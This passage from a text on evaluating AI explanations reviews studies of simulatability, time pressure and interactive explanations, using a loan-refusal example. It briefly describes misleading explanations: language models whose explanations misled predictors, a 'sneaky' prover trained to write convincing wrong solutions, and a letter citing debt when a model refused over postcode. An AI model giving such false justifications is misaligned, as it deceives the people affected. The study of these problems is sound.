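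Zhang, Karakasidis and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization*, suggest getting a signal of this kind from surveys, keywords that the user associates with an answer, or electrical recordings of the brain. They use it to train models whose predictions leave the user with little uncertainty, H(y | u), and so need less explaining. This could work well when the user is an expert. But if a lender trained its model to be predictable to applicants who believe that salary determines who gets a loan, the training would push the model towards deciding by income to match their belief.

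Guo and colleagues use the decisions that people make without the explanation as a stand-in for u, rather than asking people what they know. This is practical, but a yes-or-no decision does not show how confident the person was. Two loan officers may both refuse an applicant even if one is nearly certain and the other is guessing.

Even when u is known, mutual information is difficult to estimate for anything more complicated than the loan model. Xu and colleagues describe one popular estimator that can't return more than the logarithm of the number of cases in a batch, so with 1,024 cases its maximum is 10 bits. The error of another grows at least exponentially with the true value. Chen and colleagues also have to select features, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 out of 100. They use neural networks to approximate the selection and to maximise a lower bound on the true information.

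V-information is easier to estimate because the family V restricts the search, and Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error of an estimate made from a sample. The limit is loose, and actual errors are usually much smaller. If all forecasts stay between 1 and 99 percent, one of the limit's two terms is already about 1 bit for 1,000 cases at 90 percent confidence, which is as large as the entire uncertainty in the loan decision. That term shrinks to 0.1 bits with 100,000 cases, but few studies could ask people for that many forecasts. Keeping forecasts between 1 and 99 percent also matters because a single reader who gives a probability of zero to something that happens has infinite surprise.

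The larger difficulty is that nobody can list the prediction methods available to a person. Researchers use a trained neural network in the person's place, as *REV* does, so they measure how much information the explanation gives the network. Applying the result to applicants requires separate evidence that the same explanations are easy for both applicants and the network to use.

By comparison, δ needs only two error rates, which an experiment with readers can measure. But a lower error rate doesn't show what caused the improvement. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people used an AI system to help them judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps of the words that influenced the system raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 13). Heat maps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10).

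## Test what readers learn from explanations

The direct way to test whether an explanation helps people is to give it to some and withhold it from others. In most such studies, participants try to predict a model's outputs. How well they can do this is called the model's simulatability, and researchers usually report how much an explanation improves it.

### A study of the refusal letter

An assessor could use the following study to test whether the explanation "refused for high debt" helps the applicant described earlier choose between paying off debt and taking a second job.

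1. Recruit people who fit the specification. The developer's colleagues do not fit, however willing they are.
2. Assign them at random to groups that see the same application and differ only in the letter. One group gets a bare refusal and another gets "refused for high debt". A third gets a randomly chosen reason of about the same length, because even random highlighting raised accuracy in the hotel-review study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.
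3. Take the task from the specification. Readers say whether the lender would accept this applicant after the debt is gone, and whether it would after the second job.
4. Make sure that the letter doesn't simply contain the answer.
5. Fix the time limit, the number of readers and the smallest difference worth caring about before collecting any data.
6. Score the answers against what the model does, and tell readers so. Otherwise some will say what they think a lender ought to do.

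Step 4 is easy to get wrong. A letter that begins "refused" reveals the decision on that application. Deleting the word doesn't help if the lender prints "high debt" only on refusals, because readers can then infer the decision from the reason. Asking readers about a different application, or about the same one after a change, prevents this. It also exposes a lender that blames income in every refusal letter, because readers who believe the letter will wrongly expect the second job to lead to approval.

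### Three levels of evaluation

The study above gives real people a simplified task, since none of them owes the debt in the letter. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation by how close they come to real use.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | For the refusal letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | The people the explanation is for | The real one, or part of it | Refused applicants change something and reapply, and the assessor counts acceptances |
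| Human-grounded | Any suitable people, often laypeople | A simplified one that keeps the essentials | Volunteers predict decisions on invented applications |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A formal stand-in for quality | A program counts the reasons in each letter |

Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it measures the goal itself, but it can take a lot of experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to use explanations written by people as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation is cheaper and suits general questions about what makes an explanation good. Functionally-grounded evaluation is appropriate when experiments with people have already validated its proxy for explanation quality, when a method is immature, or when human experiments would be unethical. Researchers often skip the validation, declare that some class of models, such as short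 lists of rules, is interpretable, and then compete to build the most accurate model of that class.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks for human-grounded studies. In the first, readers pick the better of two explanations, which tests only plausibility. In forward simulation, they get an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also get the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one, the same question the applicant asks. More recent papers use "counterfactual simulation" for a task closer to prediction, in which the reader sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to an altered version.

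Many studies collect ratings instead. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), 196 people rated image classifiers for qualities such as trustworthiness and competence, and rated how satisfying the explanations were. These ratings can show whether people trust a good classifier more than a bad one, but not whether they learned how either works, since nobody had to predict anything.

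### Apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested what people gain from seeing how a model works. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment. For some participants the model used all eight, and for others it used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw a black box. The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions matched for all but one of the apartments.

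The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, those with a model guessed its prediction for each of twelve new apartments, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who could see the two-feature model guessed its predictions best, while those who could see the eight-feature model did worse than everyone else, including people given a black box.

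Participants also needed to know when to rely on the model. For ordinary apartments, its predictions were more accurate than theirs, so they would have done better to copy it. But participants who could see inside a two-feature model followed its predictions no more closely than participants who were given an eight-feature black box.

The last test was whether participants noticed the models' mistakes. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the model's numbers corrected this overpricing less than those who could not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants who had no model made better estimates than those who had one.

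Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. They also suspected anchoring, because someone who has just worked out the model's high price may stay close to it. A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In a third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing its workings no longer did any harm. In the fourth, the researchers removed one source of anchoring by no longer asking participants to guess the model's prediction, and the harm returned. It largely disappeared among participants who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Distraction therefore seems to explain much of the harm.

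The explanation was perfectly faithful because it showed participants the numbers that made up the model. The two-feature version also made the model easier to predict, but this did not lead to better prices. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, uses "utility" for whether an explanation helps users achieve their goal, and separates it from faithfulness and plausibility. The apartment results are a reason to separate it from simulatability too. If the specification names a decision, the study has to test that decision. The experiments covered one model and one kind of purchase, and the participants were laypeople, so an experienced estate agent might have used the numbers better.

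When the same readers are tested with and without an explanation, seeing the explanation can affect their later unaided answers. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price alone, then revised the estimate after seeing the model before moving on to the next apartment. Those with the visible two-feature model soon made first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they remembered the numbers from earlier apartments. The researchers therefore collected all the unaided estimates before showing anyone the model.

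### Partly correct explanations

Real explanations are often only partly right. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, measured how much this hinders readers. Their 200 participants looked at jagged lines and predicted whether an AI would assign each one to Class A or Class B. A short stretch of each line decided the class, with a peak for A and a valley for B, but the rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size. A coloured band marked the part that had supposedly mattered. The band overlapped the decisive stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the participant's group.

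The researchers wrote the rule themselves instead of using a real AI, so they knew exactly how correct each explanation was. The explanations also didn't give away the answer, because the band marked where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley there. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then made predictions for 20 more without it.

| Overlap | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
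|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy clearly fell as overlap dropped from 100 to 70 percent, where it was already close to the 50 percent expected from guessing and could fall little further. The comparison between 100 and 85 percent overlap was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues had planned for groups large enough to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points, but scores varied more than they had expected. Assessors who care about small differences will need more than 50 readers per group.

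With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80 percent of their predictions right, while many others stayed near chance, a split the averages don't show. Of those 23, 12 correctly described the peaks and valleys, nine described some other pattern and two reported none. Some of the other 11 may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, as Baer and colleagues caution. Others, like the debt adviser, may have been able to predict the decisions without knowing what caused them. A study should therefore ask readers to give the reasons for decisions as well as predict them.

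Someone who knows that a band with 55 percent overlap may have shifted sideways can still learn a lot from it by checking both sides. These participants didn't know that and learned almost nothing from it. Because every group received some explanation, the study can't show whether the misplaced bands misled people or just didn't help them.

Participants' opinions of their own understanding did not predict accuracy well. In the group with 55 percent overlap, 37 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 percent in the group with perfect explanations. No rating had an average correlation with accuracy above 0.24 across the groups.

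### Predicting a language model's answers

Mayne and colleagues used machines as readers, which allowed a much larger study. They tested 18 language models current around the end of 2025, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets of real records and dilemmas. A model might have to judge whether a patient has heart disease or diabetes, whether an employee will soon leave, or whom a car should hit.

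Each model answered a question and explained its answer. A second language model, the predictor, received the question, the answer, and a related question that typically differed in one or two features, such as the patient's age. It predicted the first model's answer to the related question twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each dataset, and averaged the results over five predictors.

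Their measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 33 percent. A rise from 94 to 96 percent also gives 33 percent. An NSG of 100 percent means the predictor is always right once it has the explanation, and a negative value means explanations made its predictions less accurate.

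Explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which gave NSGs from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest NSG, but Gemma 3 4B, which is also small, had the highest. NSG varied even more by the kind of question, averaging 6.0 percent on moral dilemmas and 42.8 percent on diabetes. Some combinations of model and dataset had negative scores. On moral dilemmas, explanations by Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4 percent, which means they made its choices harder to predict.

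Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the related question wrong after reading it. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations met this condition, depending on the model. The predictors didn't have to be right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have failed to help without misleading anyone. In the income task, highly misleading explanations were more common when the related question changed the person's education or occupation, but changes in race, sex or age made no difference. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant facts, and were not hiding social bias.

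### Does the gain measure faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues present NSG as a measure of faithfulness, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Even if this principle always holds, it doesn't imply that an explanation which helps with prediction is faithful.

In the debt adviser example, the letters that always give income as the reason raise the adviser's accuracy on ordinary applicants from 50 to 90 percent, which gives an NSG of 40 ÷ 50 = 80 percent. Although the explanation is false, this is more than double the best overall score of any model in the study. On applications where debt and income point to opposite decisions, the same letters have an NSG of −100 percent.

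Mayne and colleagues' choice of questions gives some protection. If two applications differ only in income, the false letter leads to a wrong prediction. But they drew the questions from real data, where related features tend to change together, and when both debt and income change, the false letter usually leads to a correct prediction.

They also replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer to the original question, and measured the gain again. The outside model had no access to the calculations behind the first model's answer. The last column below shows the gain from the outside model's explanations divided by the gain from the first model's own.

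| Family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Around nine-tenths of the gain therefore doesn't require access to the causes of the model's own decisions. This is probably because the models learned from similar text and weigh similar facts, so a sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease fits most of them. The outsiders' explanations may also be true of this model. But if an account of how models generally decide can get a nearly full score, a high score can't establish that an explanation reports how this model decided.

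Mayne and colleagues reply that the remaining difference is the evidence for self-knowledge. It ranges from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, is statistically distinguishable from zero in every family, and persists when the outside model is stronger. The Gemma models don't write out reasoning before they answer, so their advantage can't come from rereading it. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently the person had joined, while Claude listed several factors, including low pay and education. The related question gave the employee more education and a longer tenure. All five predictors forecast GPT-5.2's new answer correctly when given its own explanation, and all five got it wrong when given Claude's.

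This is decent evidence that a model's explanations contain information specific to that model. It is less clear whether that information is knowledge of what caused the answer. Suppose a model tends to treat tenure as important. When asked why an employee might leave, it could consider the case afresh and mention tenure, without any record of how it reached its first answer.

Mayne and colleagues also conclude that nobody could derive the extra information from the model's inputs and outputs. This goes beyond what they tested, because the outside models were explaining their own matching answers and had not studied the model's previous answers. An outside model that had seen a few hundred of those answers might give equally informative explanations. Li and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence, because they trained the outside model to describe Qwen and it still did worse than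 Qwen itself.

A comparable test on reading comprehension showed a larger gap. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a language model predicted how other models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Reading Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning for one question raised its accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting Llama's answer to another question about the same passage. The same reasoning raised its accuracy by an average of 18.2 points when predicting other models' answers, about three-quarters as much.

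Some of that benefit probably came from the reasoning's content rather than from anything it revealed about the model. In one published example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the follow-up question was when that office was founded. Any competent reader could then tell that the model would decline to answer.

Hong and Roth also found that wording matters less than content. Quoting the most influential sentence of the passage in a fixed template raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When another model turned the method's top-ranked evidence into smoother prose, the gain was only about 2 points. They also found that step-by-step reasoning helped far more than justifications written after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, whose reasoning was about five times as long as their explanations.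 Neither format is reliably better, so an assessor should test the format readers will receive.

Part of the gain in Mayne and colleagues' study also depended on the predictors' existing tendencies. When the first model's answer had stayed the same, one predictor, Qwen3-32B, wrongly predicted a change 38.8 percent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 percent with it. Mayne and colleagues rightly treat this correction as a benefit of the explanations, but a reader without this tendency would have gained less from the same text. NSG therefore depends on both the explanation and the reader, so it measures interpretability for a particular agent better than it measures explainability.

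### From machine readers to people

If the specified agent is a machine, such as one of the data-analysis programs that Singh and colleagues studied, the test should use a machine reader. A machine reader can also stand in for a person, but by Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, researchers must first validate it against people.

AI predictors also differ in how much they gain from explanations. Qwen3-32B's accuracy, averaged over the models it had to predict, rose from 65.0 to 76.9 percent with explanations, an NSG of 34 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger predictor, improved from 79.4 to 84.2 percent, an NSG of 23 percent, though on a smaller sample. The five predictors agreed fairly well about which models explained themselves best, but people might rank them differently.

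Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave the same kind of task to people and machines. They used yes-or-no questions that required some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Readers saw GPT-4's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question.

The accuracy of 28 volunteers rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent when they had explanations. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Accuracy rose for five of the seven kinds of follow-up question, stayed the same for one and fell for one. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and some abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that turned out to be irrelevant. The volunteers were students interested in AI, and most used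 language models often, so typical loan applicants might do no better.

Machine readers appeared to gain far more than the volunteers, roughly 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. The volunteers had to choose yes or no, whereas the models could decline to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. In one set of questions, the weaker model answered 56.6 percent of cases without explanations and 91.4 percent with them. Its score rose from 47.6 to 80.7 percent, a gain of 33 points, but its accuracy on the cases it answered rose only from 84.3 to 88.2 percent. If it had guessed at random instead of declining, its score would have risen from about 69 to 85 percent, a gain of 16 points.

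That is still much more than people gained. The machines' individual predictions were also poor substitutes for people's. On questions both answered, their predictions matched about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two coin tosses.

Machine readers are still useful before a human study because they can cheaply check thousands of explanations, discard those that help no reader, and find test cases where a true explanation and a false one lead to different predictions. An assessor could then give those cases to a few dozen people who fit the specification and check whether the explanations that helped the machines also help people. If the explanations don't help people, the machines' scores are not evidence of what an applicant will learn from a letter.

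## Allow for limited time and effort

A loan officer who works with one system for years can learn where it goes wrong without reading explanations, by seeing which loans turn out badly. In their 2020 paper on urgent military decisions, Tomsett and colleagues describe people who don't get that experience. Armed forces may form a coalition quickly and share AI services over an unreliable network. Which services an analyst can reach depends on location and the state of the network, so the analyst may have to rely on a partner's system for the first time in the middle of an operation. The system's input is also likely to differ from its training data, because the setting is new and the enemy adapts.

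The analyst would normally learn the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong, from experience. There is no time for that in an operation like this, so Tomsett and colleagues want the system to provide explanations and estimates of its own uncertainty. The aim is trust calibration, or matching one's trust in a system to how well it performs. They call it rapid trust calibration when someone must do it quickly and separately for each output.

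In their example, a classifier identifies types of enemy vehicle from camera images. The explanation for one classification shows the analyst that the classifier relied on the vehicle's camouflage. The analyst suspects a mistake, knowing that the enemy uses several camouflage patterns regardless of vehicle type. Someone without that knowledge could not tell from the explanation that the classifier's reason was bad.

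The classifier then labels a vehicle whose pattern never appeared in its training data, and the analyst doesn't know this. For an image this unfamiliar, the classifier's activations may mean nothing, so an explanation based on them could mislead. The analyst needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is different and arises when, for example, a familiar kind of picture lacks the details needed to tell two familiar vehicles apart. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the analyst shouldn't rely on the label, whatever reason accompanies it.

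Tomsett and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived" and report no experiment. They also concede that estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard to validate, so the analyst may be replacing a doubtful explanation with an estimate that is also doubtful.

Whether camouflage caused the classification doesn't depend on how much time the analyst has. Intervention tests compare an explanation with the system, so the reader's time doesn't affect their results. The explanation "refused for high debt" is equally true whether the applicant has ten seconds or a month to read it. A deadline changes how much of an explanation the reader can use, and so how interpretable the system is to them. But a designer who shortens an explanation to fit the deadline has written a new one, and has to test its faithfulness again.

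### What complexity costs in seconds

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how long people need to use explanations of different sizes and forms. They recruited 900 people online and kept 367 after screening. Participants read rules for which food or medicine suited an alien, then answered questions about the rules. The researchers chose aliens to stop people from using what they already knew.

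| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Concepts spelled out where they apply, not defined separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |

New concepts had statistically clear effects in both settings, while lines and items had clear effects in only one. People answered faster when a concept was spelled out than when they had to look up its definition, even though spelling it out made the lines longer. Lage and colleagues suspect that separate definitions make rules harder to scan.

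None of these changes had a statistically clear effect on accuracy. The participants had no deadline, and their instructions put accuracy before speed, so they could take longer instead of making more mistakes. Under a deadline, they would probably make more mistakes, though the experiments did not test this. Going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds, which hardly matters to an applicant with ten minutes but would use up most of the time for an analyst with thirty seconds.

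The time readers need also depends on the question. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge whether a change to the input would affect a recommendation's correctness than to work out a recommendation themselves. A refused applicant asks the slower kind of question, so a test that times readers only on predictions will underestimate how long the applicant needs.

Later work confirms that the form of an explanation affects how long people spend on it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and chose again. The second choice took 1.9 times as long with an explanation that highlighted the important features as with the suggestion alone, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text explanation. But people can spend time on an explanation without learning from it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive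 and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the most persuasive explanations slowed people down, while overall accuracy did not differ between types of explanation.

### Advice under time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, also asked people to treat sick aliens. In their second experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to prescribe medicine for as many aliens as they could. Some saw a countdown for the whole session and a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI's recommendations, which came with a short explanation, would have scored 0.70 on average.

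| Help | Score, no timers | Seconds | Flawed advice followed | Score, timers | Seconds | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | – | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Advice with the question | 0.77 | 76 | 41% | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 0.79 | 79 | 36% | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Advice shown with the question raised the score by 0.23 with timers but by only 0.11 without them, because people without help did better when they had more time. The groups without help were small, so chance could account for the difference.

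With timers, participants who saw the advice alongside the question scored almost as well as without them, but they gave the AI's answer in 59 percent of the cases where it was wrong or inferior, up from 41 percent. An assessor who looked only at scores would miss this change in how people used the advice. The experiment also cannot separate the explanation's contribution from the recommendation's, because participants always saw the two together.

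In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 pathology study with 28 participants, an index of reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. *Offloading Score*, also from 2026, found that people with less time delegated more of their work to AI tools and made fewer changes to what the tools produced.

However, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people were more likely to abandon their initial decision for the AI's when they had more time. The conflict may partly depend on whether people answer before seeing the advice. Copying the advice saves effort for someone who sees it first, but someone who has already answered can save effort by keeping that answer. This can't fully explain the conflict, since Swaroop and colleagues' participants who answered first also followed flawed advice slightly more often with timers.

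### Solutions for people with 45 seconds

Developers can train a model to write for readers with little time. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a language model only for correct answers to school maths problems. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and made about 16,000 judgements in total. They were slower and less accurate on solutions the model wrote after this training than on those it wrote before.

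The researchers then trained the model against a much smaller one that estimated whether solutions were correct. The large model earned rewards for correct solutions that the small model rated highly when it played a "helpful" role, and for wrong ones that the small model rated highly when it played a "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers retrained the small model on both kinds of solution. By the end, the large model solved substantially more problems than it had before any training, and contractors could check its helpful solutions about as well as its original ones. It still solved fewer problems than the version trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

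*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by keeping the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite the first model's solutions in a checkable form. Accuracy did not fall, but the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution lets a reader verify the answer without knowing how the model reached it. A lender's letter could therefore justify refusing a loan without giving the cause of the refusal. If the model had refused because of the applicant's postcode, the letter could still cite the applicant's debt and a policy that forbids lending to people with high debt, which anyone could check in 45 seconds.

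### Put a time limit in the test

The specification of the agent already states how much time the agent has. A test can apply that limit as follows.

1. Take the limit from the real situation, not from how long volunteers choose to spend. Lage and colleagues give the example of a false positive rate after at most two minutes of thought.
2. Start the clock when the first word appears. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* started it only after the text had finished appearing word by word, and so left out whatever people had read by then.
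3. Time the reading and thinking separately from any questionnaire. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), the timer also ran while people entered ratings. Explanations added 6 percent to the median time in one sample and 80 to 158 percent, depending on the scenario, in another that used the same materials.
4. Stop everyone at the limit and ask for their best guess.
5. Repeat the test at several limits, with different people at each. Swaroop and colleagues first tried switching timers on and off for the same 159 people, who went on working fast after the timers had disappeared.
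6. Include a group without the explanation at every limit, because they can use extra time too.

### Gain against minutes

The results give a curve for each explanation. With b for the time limit in minutes,

gain(b) = average error without the explanation after b minutes − average error with it after b minutes.

The assessor plots the gain against b. In terms of V-information, each value of b fixes a different family V. Swaroop and colleagues drew similar plots of accuracy against response time, but they had only two time conditions, which are too few to show a curve's shape.

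In a hypothetical example, two groups of readers predict a lender's decisions on applications with various debts and incomes, each using a faithful explanation. One group has the sentence "refused for high debt". The other has a two-page guide that states the exact debt limit, explains which debts count and works through some cases.

| Time limit | Correct, no explanation | Correct, sentence | Gain | Correct, guide | Gain |
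|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 52% | 2 points |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 74% | 24 points | 64% | 14 points |
| 10 minutes | 52% | 75% | 23 points | 86% | 34 points |
| 30 minutes | 55% | 76% | 21 points | 95% | 40 points |

The sentence is more useful at three minutes and the guide at ten, so the curves cross somewhere in between. Readers learn nearly all they can from the sentence in the first minute, and studying it longer won't show them how much debt is too much. The guide contains that figure, but they have to work through definitions before they can use it. The gain from the sentence falls slightly after three minutes, as people without it start to catch up.

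An assessor who tested only at one minute would advise the lender to scrap the guide, while one who tested only at thirty minutes would advise scrapping the sentence. If applicants differ in how long they have, the assessor can weight the gain at each time limit by the share of applicants with that much time. The lender could also print the sentence at the top of the guide, which might serve both applicants with little time and those with more.

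For people with a queue of cases, score per minute is a more useful comparison than score per case. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed study, people scored slightly higher per alien when they saw advice after giving a first answer (0.76) than when they saw it with the question (0.74). But they earned about 1.08 points per minute when the advice came with the question, compared with 0.83 when it came after, because they got through more aliens.

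### Can readers just ask for what is missing?

Readers of a fixed explanation spend some of their time on things they already know. If they could question the system instead, they might need so little time that deadlines would no longer matter. This idea has some merit. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) points out that dashboard users first have to work out which view answers their question, which is hard without training in machine learning. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites early evidence that people answer questions about a model faster in conversation than with static displays.

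*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for interactivity. In the study, 125 students checked solutions to school maths problems, either as plain text or in one of three interactive formats they could step through. Students given plain text judged 73.5 percent of solutions correctly, compared with 80.6 to 85.6 percent for those given the interactive formats. The plain-text group spent 65 seconds on each solution and the interactive groups spent 58 to 60, but no interactive format was significantly faster.

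Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90 percent, more than any group did. Finding the faulty step is a better test, and the interactive formats had a larger lead on it, with 79.3 to 85.2 percent against 66.1 percent. However, they also added colour coding and a summary of the problem, which a static page could include. The students had no time limit and could not ask questions, so the study tests how they navigate an explanation rather than how they ask for missing information.

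Other results are less favourable. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Plain step-by-step text was best for finding errors, although people preferred another format. In *Patient-centered visualization of multistage cancer treatment trajectories* (2026), which did not involve AI explanations, people answered 87 percent of questions correctly with a redesigned static timeline, taking 26 seconds per question, and 81 percent with an interactive version, taking 32 seconds.

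Conversation can also make people too trusting. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) found that a conversational interface gave people a better understanding of an AI system than a dashboard did. Both groups relied on the system too much, and more fluent conversation from a language model made this worse.

Questions also take time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who checks a language model's claim with a fixed amount of effort. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but it leaves less effort for the other checks and could wrongly reject a true claim. In the paper's example, the person must keep the chance of accepting a wrong matrix product below 5 percent. Multiplying the matrices out once is only guaranteed to limit that chance to 6.2 percent, because people make slips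 in long calculations, while five small random checks with the same total effort are guaranteed to limit it to 3.3 percent. If the long calculation is half as demanding, its guaranteed limit is 3.4 percent, which is enough without further checks. These figures are based on assumed difficulties, not measurements of people, but they show why splitting a review into questions helps only if each question is easy enough.

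Readers must also know what to ask. A refused applicant who believes that salary determines the decision will probably ask about salary first. A truthful system replies that a higher income would not have helped, and the applicant must think of another question. With two factors, the delay is small. But if the application form has 30 fields and each exchange takes 40 seconds, the applicant can ask only 15 questions in ten minutes and may not ask about debt. The applicant could ask "What should I change?", but then the system selects what to report, as it does in a letter.

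## Require that a named agent can know the cause

Applicants who have to think of the right question may run out of time before they learn what decided their case. A designer can instead require the system to ensure that anyone it refuses is in a position to know why. This requirement combines explainability and interpretability because it covers both the cause of the refusal and what the refused person can know about it.

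In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis argued that to explain an event is to give "some information about its causal history". A car crash may result from an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each with causes of its own. Nobody could list them all, so every explanation is partial. When people argue about whether the tyre or the driver was "the" cause, they disagree only about which part of the history matters for their purposes. The information can also be negative. Saying that a CIA officer was present by coincidence when a dignitary dropped dead tells us that no plot was among the recent causes.

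Lewis also listed how explaining can go wrong. The information may be false or too weak to rule much out. It may also be true and strong but already known to the recipient, about the wrong part of the causal history, or too disorganized to understand. Lewis thought none of these problems was special to explanation, since the same things can go wrong when someone describes Melbourne's rail and tram network.

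### What the agent already knows

Lewis did not mind whether information the listener already has is called an explanation, but the definition in *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) excludes it. Halpern and Pearl borrow the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not the dangers of asbestos needs to hear that the fibres cause cancer, while someone who already knows the dangers needs to hear about his job.

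*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) restates the definition and applies it to a well-known puzzle. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway. The definition therefore lets a tester hold other actual facts fixed, such as the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With that fact fixed, the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because there is no true fact that, when held fixed, makes the shattering depend on it.

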